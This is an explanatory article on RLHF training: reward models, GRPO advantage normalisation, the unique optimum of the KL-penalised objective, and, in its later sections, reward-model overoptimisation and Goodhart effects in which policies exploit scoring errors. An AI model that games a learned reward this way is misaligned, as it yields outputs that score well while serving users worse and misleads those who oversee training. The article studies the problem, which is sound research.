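# Why language models optimise against a learned reward and never reach a stopping point on subjective tasks

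## Training on a learned score, and what "stopping" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any given prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and RLHF shifts that distribution using scores from a second model that engineers have trained on people's judgements. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, Anthropic has used it for Claude, and Meta has used it for Llama.

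Engineers use a learned score when they cannot write down what makes an output good. A model that gets every sum right cannot improve at sums, but a reader can nearly always imagine a better draft of an essay. Whether a model trained to write essays for a score ever reaches a point where it should stop depends on what "stop" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### From comparisons to a score

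The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one output is better than another, without a rating of how good either is. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any general sense. The labeller only found it better than the alternatives shown, so when two essays are both bad, one is still marked as better.

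A reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues took a model that they had already trained on the contractors' examples, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

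Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 0.8 gives about 0.69, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that the labellers actually made. (The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.)

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose an arbitrary zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns for this reason that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". The formula also has no maximum score. Raising A's score always raises the predicted probability a little further,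 and no finite score brings it to 1.

### One essay prompt through the loop

Suppose the prompt asks for a short essay on whether a city should close its centre to cars. The policy writes four drafts, which differ because it samples each token. The reward model takes the prompt and a draft and returns one score for the whole draft, without showing how each paragraph affected it. Say the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1.

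The average is 0.6. Subtracting it from each score gives each draft's advantage: +0.6, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.7. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) computed the advantage this way to train models to write short fiction. The training step then changes the policy's parameters slightly, making the tokens of the first and third drafts more likely and those of the other two less likely. A larger advantage, positive or negative, produces a larger change, and a clipping rule limits how far the policy moves in one step. Every token in a draft shares the draft's advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy sentence in the best draft as much as its best sentence.

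After many such steps, the policy is given a similar prompt and writes four new drafts, which score 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The average is now 1.2. An essay that scored 1.2 was the best of the first group and received the largest push upwards, but in this group it would receive no push because the average has risen as the policy has learned to score higher. Ouyang and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which uses a separate estimate of the expected score instead of a group average, but it also favours outputs that score above the expectation.

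One brake acts on the loop. Engineers keep a copy of the policy as it stood before reward training, called the reference model, and measure how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from it. The measure is the KL divergence. The policy is then trained to maximise

average learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

where λ, the KL weight, sets the strength of the penalty (many papers write it β). A large λ holds the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which means pushing a learned reward past the point where true quality stops rising with it. True quality here is how good the output is by the standard that the score is meant to stand for.

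### Tasks that a program can mark

Some tasks need no reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, calls a reward verifiable when a program decides it, rather than a person or "another neural network that can be fooled". For example, a program can give 1 to the answer 408 for 17 × 24 and 0 to anything else, or run code against its tests. Scores on these verifiable tasks have a maximum that everyone can recognise.

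A subjective task has no such check. In February 2025 Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both poems, and asked his readers which was better. He contrasted this with asking who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer. Many of the requests people make of language models are more like the poem. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' data, and Motwani and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that open-ended generation accounts for 56.4% of use.

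Developers now train the same model on both rule-based and learned rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for code and logic, and for non-verifiable tasks a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference response. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, fall between the two. An LLM judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs) assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

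A single request often combines both kinds of task. A program can check that the essay on cars stays within a word limit, but it cannot judge whether the third paragraph is needed.

### A finished model is only sampling

The loop runs only during training. When a user asks a finished model for an essay, no gradient step updates its parameters, and usually no reward model is running. The exception is best-of-n sampling, in which the operator draws n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, but this doesn't change the model's parameters either. Lambert reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

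A language model ends an essay by drawing a special end-of-text token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that the token's probability is the probability that a text consists of exactly the words written so far, given that it begins with them. This probability doesn't measure quality, and a bad essay ends by the same process as a good one. In *Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020), a study of GPT-2 on stories and Chinese essays, the length of a generated text is the step at which the model draws the token.

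Reward training affects the end-of-sequence token indirectly. The token is part of the draft like any other, so if short drafts score well, training makes an early ending more likely. The policy learns to favour certain lengths this way, but it does not learn to check whether the current essay is good enough.

### Four senses of stopping

With the loop in view, the four meanings of "stopping" are easier to hold apart.

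1. Training updates shrink to zero. The policy goes on writing drafts and the reward model goes on scoring them, but the scores no longer push the parameters in any direction.
2. The training objective has an optimum. Some policy exists that no other policy beats on the objective, whether or not training ever finds it.
3. True quality peaks. At some point in training the essays stop getting better by the standard the score is meant to stand for, whatever the score does afterwards.
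4. A model asked to revise declares a draft finished. It returns the text unchanged, or answers that the text needs no more work.

Senses 1 to 3 concern training, and sense 4 concerns a model in use. None of them guarantees another. If the policy's four drafts on the cars prompt all receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, even if all four are poor and far better essays exist. Training can also approach an objective's optimum for a long time without reaching it.

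Motwani and colleagues trained a model on short fiction against one fixed rubric, with an LLM judge giving each story a score between 0 and 1. The training score climbed steadily until it was close to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained one showed no consistent improvement over the same run. Judged by the score alone, the run was nearing a stop in sense 1, while in sense 3 there was little further gain to be had. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the comparisons as a stand-in for true quality, so the result shows two automatic judgements diverging and is only indirect evidence about human readers.

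Every training run ends because engineers end it. Lambert says the final model is often the one that exists once performance has saturated. People make that decision by looking at a chart, and it is separate from all four senses of "stopping".

### The argument in premises

The claim that models trained on a learned reward never reach a stopping point on subjective tasks rests on an argument that usually goes unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

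- Training favours whatever scores higher.
- On a subjective task, some draft nearly always scores higher.
- The score is not quality.
- So optimisation runs on past the point of benefit.

The premise about what training favours nearly describes the training step, except that for some drafts the KL penalty outweighs a high score. The premise that the score is not quality is also largely undisputed. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well the language model performs in use. But this premise doesn't establish the conclusion on its own, because a score can differ from quality and still rise and fall with it. The conclusion follows only if the two diverge as the score climbs, and only experiments can show when that happens.

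The dispute, which arises in senses 1 and 2, is over the premise that some draft nearly always scores higher. This could mean that for any essay, some other possible text would score higher, which matters for whether the objective has an optimum. It could also mean that the drafts the policy actually writes keep differing in score, which matters for whether the updates shrink to zero.

Lambert writes that most reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour, "whereas models of human preferences cannot". The obvious reply is that a reward model, once trained, is a fixed function. People's tastes may be unsettled and may change, but the policy is trained to maximise that function minus a KL penalty, and whether this objective has an optimum is a mathematical question.

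*Rubric Curriculum RL* contains evidence both for and against the updates reaching a stopping point. Its near-maximal training score suggests that scores on a subjective task can stop rising when a judge grades on a scale with a maximum. But Motwani and colleagues also rewarded each draft by the share of other drafts in its group that it beat, which sets no fixed target. One draft can beat another however good the whole group has become, and they argue that such rewards do not saturate in the same way. If they are right, whether the updates stop depends on how engineers build the score as well as on the nature of essays.

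Sense 4 lies outside the argument because all three premises are about training, and a model revising an essay for a user is only sampling. Reward training may have left the model with a habit of always finding something to change, or of approving whatever it has written. We can only find out which by testing finished models.

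## When the training signal runs out, and when it does not

Two of the four senses of stopping can be written as short formulas and tested with small examples. One is whether training updates shrink to zero, and the other is whether the training objective has an optimum.

### What one training step does

Each training step follows the policy gradient. The change to the policy's parameters is proportional to

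average over the sampled drafts of: advantage × gradient of log π(draft | prompt)

where π(draft | prompt) is the probability that the policy writes that draft for that prompt. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the draft more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that for a draft taken on its own, the sign of the advantage alone decides whether its probability rises or falls. If an error in the learned reward flips the sign, training reinforces a draft that it should have discouraged.

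The essay prompt about cars used the simplest advantage, which is the score minus the group's average. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), adds a division:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 outputs per question and used their average score in place of the separate model that proximal policy optimisation uses. It also argues that the method suits reward models, because these are also trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question.

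*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. So whenever the scores differ, some drafts fall below the average and training makes them less likely, even if every draft in the group is excellent. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the squared advantages in such a group average exactly 1, so their overall size is the same however small the differences in score. The advantages are all zero only when every draft gets the same score.

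### Eight correct answers to a sum

Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 each time. Every answer scores 1, so each difference from the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation. The formula for the advantage then gives zero divided by zero, and implementations set the result to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes nothing to the update in this case, which leaves only the KL penalty if the engineers use one.

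*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with both right and wrong answers. In its runs, the share of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept growing. *PAPO* (2026) measured the same effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over training while accuracy levelled off. This is stopping in sense 1, and it happens without anyone designing it.

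A group of eight answers gives no training signal when all eight are wrong, just as when all eight are right, because the rewards tie either way. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, the hardest prompts contributed to training in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. A small group can also make a prompt look solved when it isn't. A model that gets a sum right 95% of the time will produce eight correct answers in a row about 66% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's filter for this reason, because it discards both very hard prompts and nearly solved ones.

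The signal also runs out only on what the program checks. *PAPO* points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess receive the same advantage if both end in the right answer. A mathematician could still rank eight correct solutions by elegance, much as a reader ranks essays. Training on a math problem has a stopping point because the program checks only the answer.

The kind of score therefore matters more than the kind of task. *DeepSeekMath* trained on school mathematics with a learned reward model, so eight correct solutions could receive eight different scores and continue to update the policy. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses an accuracy reward on questions of opinion and shows that learning also stalls there when every answer in a group receives the same reward. An LLM judge that grades essays in whole marks out of ten would also produce many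 ties.

Engineers mostly treat a tied group as wasted computation. Adding the resampling step raised DAPO's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50, because the computation went to prompts the model could still learn from. Others try to get a training signal from the tied group itself. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one such method, RL-ZVP, which computes advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. Training with RL-ZVP therefore keeps updating the model on a sum that it always gets right.

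### Four essays that are nearly equal

A reward model usually returns a number with many decimal places, so two different essays hardly ever tie. Compare two groups of four:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 | 7.15 | 0.11 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 5.5 | 3.35 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The two groups have identical advantages. But if these are Bradley-Terry scores, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the best essay to the worst about 57% of the time when the lead is 0.3, which is close to a coin toss, and more than 99.9% of the time when it is 9. The division removes this information, so a trivial difference pushes the policy as hard as a huge one.

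(Some implementations compute the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 for both groups.)

A reward model is also most likely to get small differences wrong. In the group scored 7.0 to 7.3, an error of 0.07 in the second essay's score is enough to move it from below average to above it. In the group scored 1 to 10, the same change would take an error of more than 2. To address this, Ono and colleagues built a method that gives less weight to drafts whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model.

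Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as a true value plus noise. When the true values lie close together, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the spread scales that noise up to the size of a real difference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users against a learned reward, with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts and from 48.7% to 52.6% on general instructions, as judged by GPT-4o. The error ranges on the creative-writing figures overlap slightly, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, the division made little difference, as their analysis predicts for scores without noise.

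*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same effect in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". The reward model gives similar images almost the same score, and the division turns the small differences into large advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found a version in language-model agents (models that act over many steps). Even a small bonus with a capped total can dominate the advantage when the attempts in a group otherwise score alike. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, so capping the reward does not hold the advantage to the same limit.

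One repair is to put a floor under the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its version of the formula. With a floor of 0.5, the four nearly equal essays would receive advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A floor of 0.001 would leave their advantages unchanged. Choosing a floor that helps requires deciding how large a difference between essays is worth learning from.

### Leaving out the division

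*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes the simplest repair, which is to drop the division. The resulting algorithm is called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). The paper objects that, in mathematics, dividing gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong, because their scores have the smallest spread. *What Broke & Why* illustrates this with a group that splits seven to one. By the formula, a lone wrong answer among eight receives −2.65, while in an even split every answer receives 1 or −1.

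*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, argues in favour of the division on the grounds that it keeps the signal reliable when rewards are sparse, by amplifying what differences there are. The choice matters less than it might seem for right-or-wrong rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO and Dr. GRPO both end with every prompt solved, and differ only in how they distribute the training pressure along the way.

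The choice matters more for essays because they have no such endpoint. Without the division, essays scored 7.0 to 7.3 receive advantages between −0.15 and 0.15, while essays scored 1 to 10 receive advantages between −4.5 and 4.5. The close group now pushes the policy thirty times less than the wide group. As the policy's drafts converge in score, the push shrinks, but it doesn't reach zero while any difference remains.

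Even this fading is partial. Common optimisers such as AdamW, which DAPO uses, divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. If the spread of rewards narrows on one prompt, that prompt loses influence relative to the rest, but if it narrows on all of them together, the optimiser restores much of the lost step size.

Training on pairs raises a related problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. For each pair, the update makes the preferred text more likely and the other less likely. The update is weighted by the probability, under the policy's current implied scores, that people would have preferred the other text. This weight starts at one half for every pair and falls as the policy learns to score the preferred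 text higher, but it stays above zero for any finite gap between the scores.

Every comparison in the data has a winner, even if the labeller couldn't choose between two essays and picked one at random. That pair looks the same in training as a clear decision. If many people had judged it and split evenly, their votes would have cancelled out, but with only one vote, the policy learns a preference that nobody held. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) changes the training method so that the data can include ties.

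### The penalised objective has exactly one optimum

The premise that some draft nearly always scores higher has held up fairly well so far, because under a finely graded score the drafts keep getting different scores, and those differences keep producing updates. The best objection is that training on a learned reward normally includes a KL penalty, which gives the objective exactly one best policy.

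The proof takes a few lines. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of draft y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability of it, and r(y) for its reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ref(y))

Now define a candidate policy by raising or lowering the reference probabilities according to the reward:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) over all drafts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

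r(y) = λ log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + λ log Z

and putting this expression in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = λ log Z − λ × KL divergence of π from π*

The term λ log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* scores strictly higher than every other policy. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the objective in this way, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same result by showing that the objective is strictly concave (it has a single peak). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for π* to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

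The result holds for essays as well as arithmetic, because the proof doesn't depend on where the reward came from. Lambert's statement that models of human preferences cannot return an explicit optimal behaviour is therefore too strong for a reward model that has finished training and is combined with a KL penalty.

Updates can also stop at the optimum. There, each draft's reward minus its share of the penalty, λ log(π(y)/ref(y)), equals λ log Z, which is the same for every draft. If the advantage counts the penalty as part of the reward, as in Ono and colleagues' formulation, every advantage is therefore zero even though the raw scores still differ. GRPO applies the penalty outside the advantage, so its updates can vanish only when the gradients from the reward and the penalty cancel.

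### λ decides where the optimum lies

Suppose the policy can write only three drafts of the essay on cars: a plain one, a polished one and an unusual one that the reference model almost never writes. The table gives the formula's results at three values of λ.

| | Plain draft | Polished draft | Unusual draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
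| Optimum at λ = 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Optimum at λ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

At λ = 1, for example, the unnormalised weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e² = 2.14 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.53, gives the probabilities in the table.

The essays and their scores are the same in every row. With λ = 4, the best policy hardly differs from the reference model, and with λ = 0.25, it almost always writes the unusual draft. At λ = 1, a policy that always wrote the highest-scoring draft would do worse on the objective (0.39) than the reference model with no further training (1.33), because the penalty for moving so far outweighs the gain in reward. So the optimum at λ = 1 is a real stopping point, but it reflects a balance between reward and distance that engineers set by choosing λ.

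Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to the reward of every draft for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rewards of 101, 102 and 105 would therefore produce the same table. Nothing in the formula corresponds to an essay being good enough, so the optimum would be the same whether all three essays were dreadful or all three were superb, as long as the gaps between their rewards were the same.

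Engineers choose the penalty weight λ according to how far they trust the reward model, not by asking when an essay is finished. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. The paper therefore sets the penalty to zero for mathematics, and *DAPO* leaves it out too.

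Some training procedures also move the optimum while the policy approaches it. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each round begins by making the current policy the new reference model, so each round has its own unique optimum. If the rewards stayed fixed and each round reached its optimum, four rounds at λ = 1 would give the same policy as one round at λ = 0.25. The unusual draft's probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.27 after one round, 0.91 after two, and over 0.999 after four. But *DeepSeekMath* also retrains the reward model between rounds, so the scores change too.

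Dividing by the standard deviation also interferes with the balance in another way. Suppose the reference model writes two drafts equally often, and λ = 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used. By the formula, the higher-scoring draft should end up with a probability of 0.92 if it scores 0.1 more than the other, and 0.56 if it scores only 0.01 more. Under GRPO's division, the size of the difference cancels out of the advantage, so training pushes the higher-scoring draft's probability close to 1 in both cases. The proof of a unique optimum holds for the objective as written, but GRPO with the division doesn't optimise exactly that objective.

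The proof covers all possible probability distributions, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal distribution may not be one of these, in which case training can at best approximate it.

### Without a penalty, some text still scores highest

Without the penalty, an optimum still exists as long as output length is limited. Li and colleagues capped outputs at 1,024 tokens and *DAPO* at 20,480. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts of exactly 1,000 tokens is about 10 to the power 4,699. That is far more than any training run could sample, but it is finite. A fixed reward model gives each text a fixed score, so at least one text must have the highest score.

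Read literally, then, the claim that another draft can always score higher is false of a trained reward model. It is true of nearly every draft that a policy will ever write, and that weaker claim is enough to keep the updates coming. The existence of a best text among so many doesn't give training a way to find it. (Whether that text would be any good as an essay is a separate matter, and the next section gives reasons for doubt.)

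Without a length limit, there may be no highest-scoring text. If every added paragraph raised the reward a little, for example, there would always be a longer text with a higher score.

Korbak and colleagues explain that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among the texts that tie for first place. Even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, this policy would give everyone who sent the prompt about cars and city centres the same essay, word for word. The paper concedes that one might want only the best output for translation or summarising. For essays, stories and brainstorming, most users would consider getting the same output every time a failure.

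### When the policy has only one draft left

A policy can also stop learning because its outputs no longer vary. If it writes the same essay four times, a fixed reward model gives all four the same score and the training signal disappears. This also happens when all eight sums are correct, but identical essay scores don't mean the policy has succeeded. If it has settled on the plain draft, with its reward of 1, it never writes the unusual draft, with its reward of 5, so training never compares the two.

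Training tends to drift in this direction. *DAPO* reports that entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, fell quickly in early runs, and that the responses in some groups became nearly identical. The paper attributes part of this to the clipping rule. Under the usual setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the rule stops rewarding further increases. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule therefore holds back unlikely choices much more than likely ones. *DAPO* raised the limit on increases from 20% to 28%, and the model's entropy recovered.

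The loss of variety is large on open-ended prompts. Li and colleagues measured how many outputs differed in meaning when a model answered the same prompt repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct outputs before GRPO training and 2.08 after it. Its win rate on general instructions rose from 31.9% to 48.7% over the same training, so the loss could not be detected from the win rate alone.

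A KL penalty works against this collapse. *ExTra* notes that the penalty still acts when every reward in a group ties, and as long as the policy retains some variety, it pulls the policy back towards the reference model's wider range. GRPO can also keep updating the policy when drafts are nearly identical. Two essays that differ in one word may differ in the third decimal place of their scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that difference into a full-sized update. If an LLM judge gives slightly different grades each time, even exact copies can receive different scores, so noise alone can keep the updates going.

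A model can learn to write better without losing variety. Li and colleagues multiplied each draft's quality score by the share of the other drafts that differed from it in meaning, and dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The same Llama model then averaged 5.49 distinct outputs, and its rating on a creative-writing benchmark rose to 905, compared with 659 under ordinary GRPO. Language models judged the writing, so the ratings are only a proxy for readers' opinions. But the policy trained with ordinary GRPO clearly still had room to improve when its drafts began to look alike.

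## When a rising score stops meaning better writing

Training can keep changing a policy as long as the policy's drafts differ in score. Sense 3 of "stopping" concerns whether those changes still improve the essays. In the usual account, true quality rises to a peak and then falls, while the learned reward keeps climbing. Researchers have measured this pattern, called overoptimisation, in several settings, but it doesn't happen under every reward model. The most common explanation, that reward models are noisy, can't account for the fall.

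### Overoptimisation is not overfitting

A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new ones. Lambert points out that both results measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at what the reward model measures, and can do so on new prompts too, but the reward model measures something other than quality. On a new prompt, an overoptimised policy may write an essay that scores very well but that readers dislike.

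Engineers can detect overfitting by testing on prompts held back from training, but this doesn't work for overoptimisation because the score may be high on those prompts too. They need a second measure of quality. Lambert describes a partial one from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two models to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This test catches errors peculiar to one half of the data. If the people who made the comparisons in both halves shared a bias, both reward models would learn it, and their scores would keep rising together.

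### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring it many times, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the gold model, and treated its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher score as the winner. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to track how quality changed.

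They optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. They plotted both sets of results against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 100 drafts gives d = 1.9, and the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

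best-of-n: quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b·log d)

Quality here is the gold score relative to the starting policy, which scores zero. The positive constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They say the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

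### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 drafts. It falls back to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the selected outputs are worse than those of the starting policy. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is about 4.5, and returns to zero at about d = 12.

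The learned reward doesn't change noticeably at either peak. In these experiments it kept rising after the gold score began to fall, eventually in a roughly straight line as d increased. Calculating where the peak lies requires a and b, which both come from fitting the gold scores. An engineer who has only the learned reward therefore can't calculate the peak, or tell from a chart of the training run that the policy has passed it.

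Larger reward models moved the peak further out. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient b shrank as reward models grew while a stayed about the same, which made the peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 of them did hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy gained less from training because it started out better.

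Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, quality followed the same curve against distance, but the policy stopped earlier along it. They compare this effect to ending training early. The penalised objective has a unique optimum, as the previous section showed, but that optimum need not be at the peak of true quality. The policy stops short of the peak if λ is too high and goes past it if λ is too low. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement of this kind, although they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

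The gold model is also a limitation because it is itself a reward model. These experiments therefore measure how a small reward model's scores diverge from those of a larger one in the same family, and leave out any gap between what the original labellers chose and what they wanted. The prompts were general instructions, not essay questions, and the policies were versions of GPT-3.

### Noisy scoring does not make quality fall

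The common explanation of overoptimisation is partly right. Because every judge makes mistakes, a policy that selects hard enough for a high score is supposed to end up selecting for those mistakes. A small calculation shows which part of this explanation holds.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's drafts follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

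Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of that score is real:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 1.8. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
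| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The explanation is right that the score overstates the winner's quality by more and more as the number of drafts grows, but the quality column never goes down. A worse judge slows the rise in quality without reversing it. If the error has a variance of 4, quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, yet the winner's quality still rises from about 1.1 with 100 drafts to 1.7 with 10,000. Selecting from more drafts under this kind of noise wastes computation and inflates scores, but it never makes the chosen essay worse on average.

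Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula. If noise of this kind were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the learned reward. In their experiments the gold score fell, so there must have been another problem.

### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens when they are more common. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, exp(t·x) × P(value > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. The distribution of financial returns is a familiar example, but the normal distribution is not heavy-tailed.

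A draft with a score of 6 might have 3 points of quality and 3 of error, or no quality and 6 points of error. If quality and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the even split is about 8,100 times as likely, because two fairly rare values are much more likely together than one extremely rare value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), the blog post that grew into the paper, contrasts this with a heavy-tailed case in which the probability density is proportional to exp(−√|x|). With that density, the draft with no quality is nearly three times as likely as the even split.

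If the tail of the error is sufficiently heavier than the tail of the quality, then, the highest scores are almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected quality of drafts above a score threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. They call this outcome catastrophic, by which they mean that optimising hard ends up no better than not optimising at all. (One reader of the blog post thought the word too strong for a return to the starting point.)

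Their simulations of best-of-n matched the theory. With normal errors, the winning draft's quality kept rising up to 65,536 drafts. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first, then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 drafts. With the most extreme distribution, it never rose noticeably.

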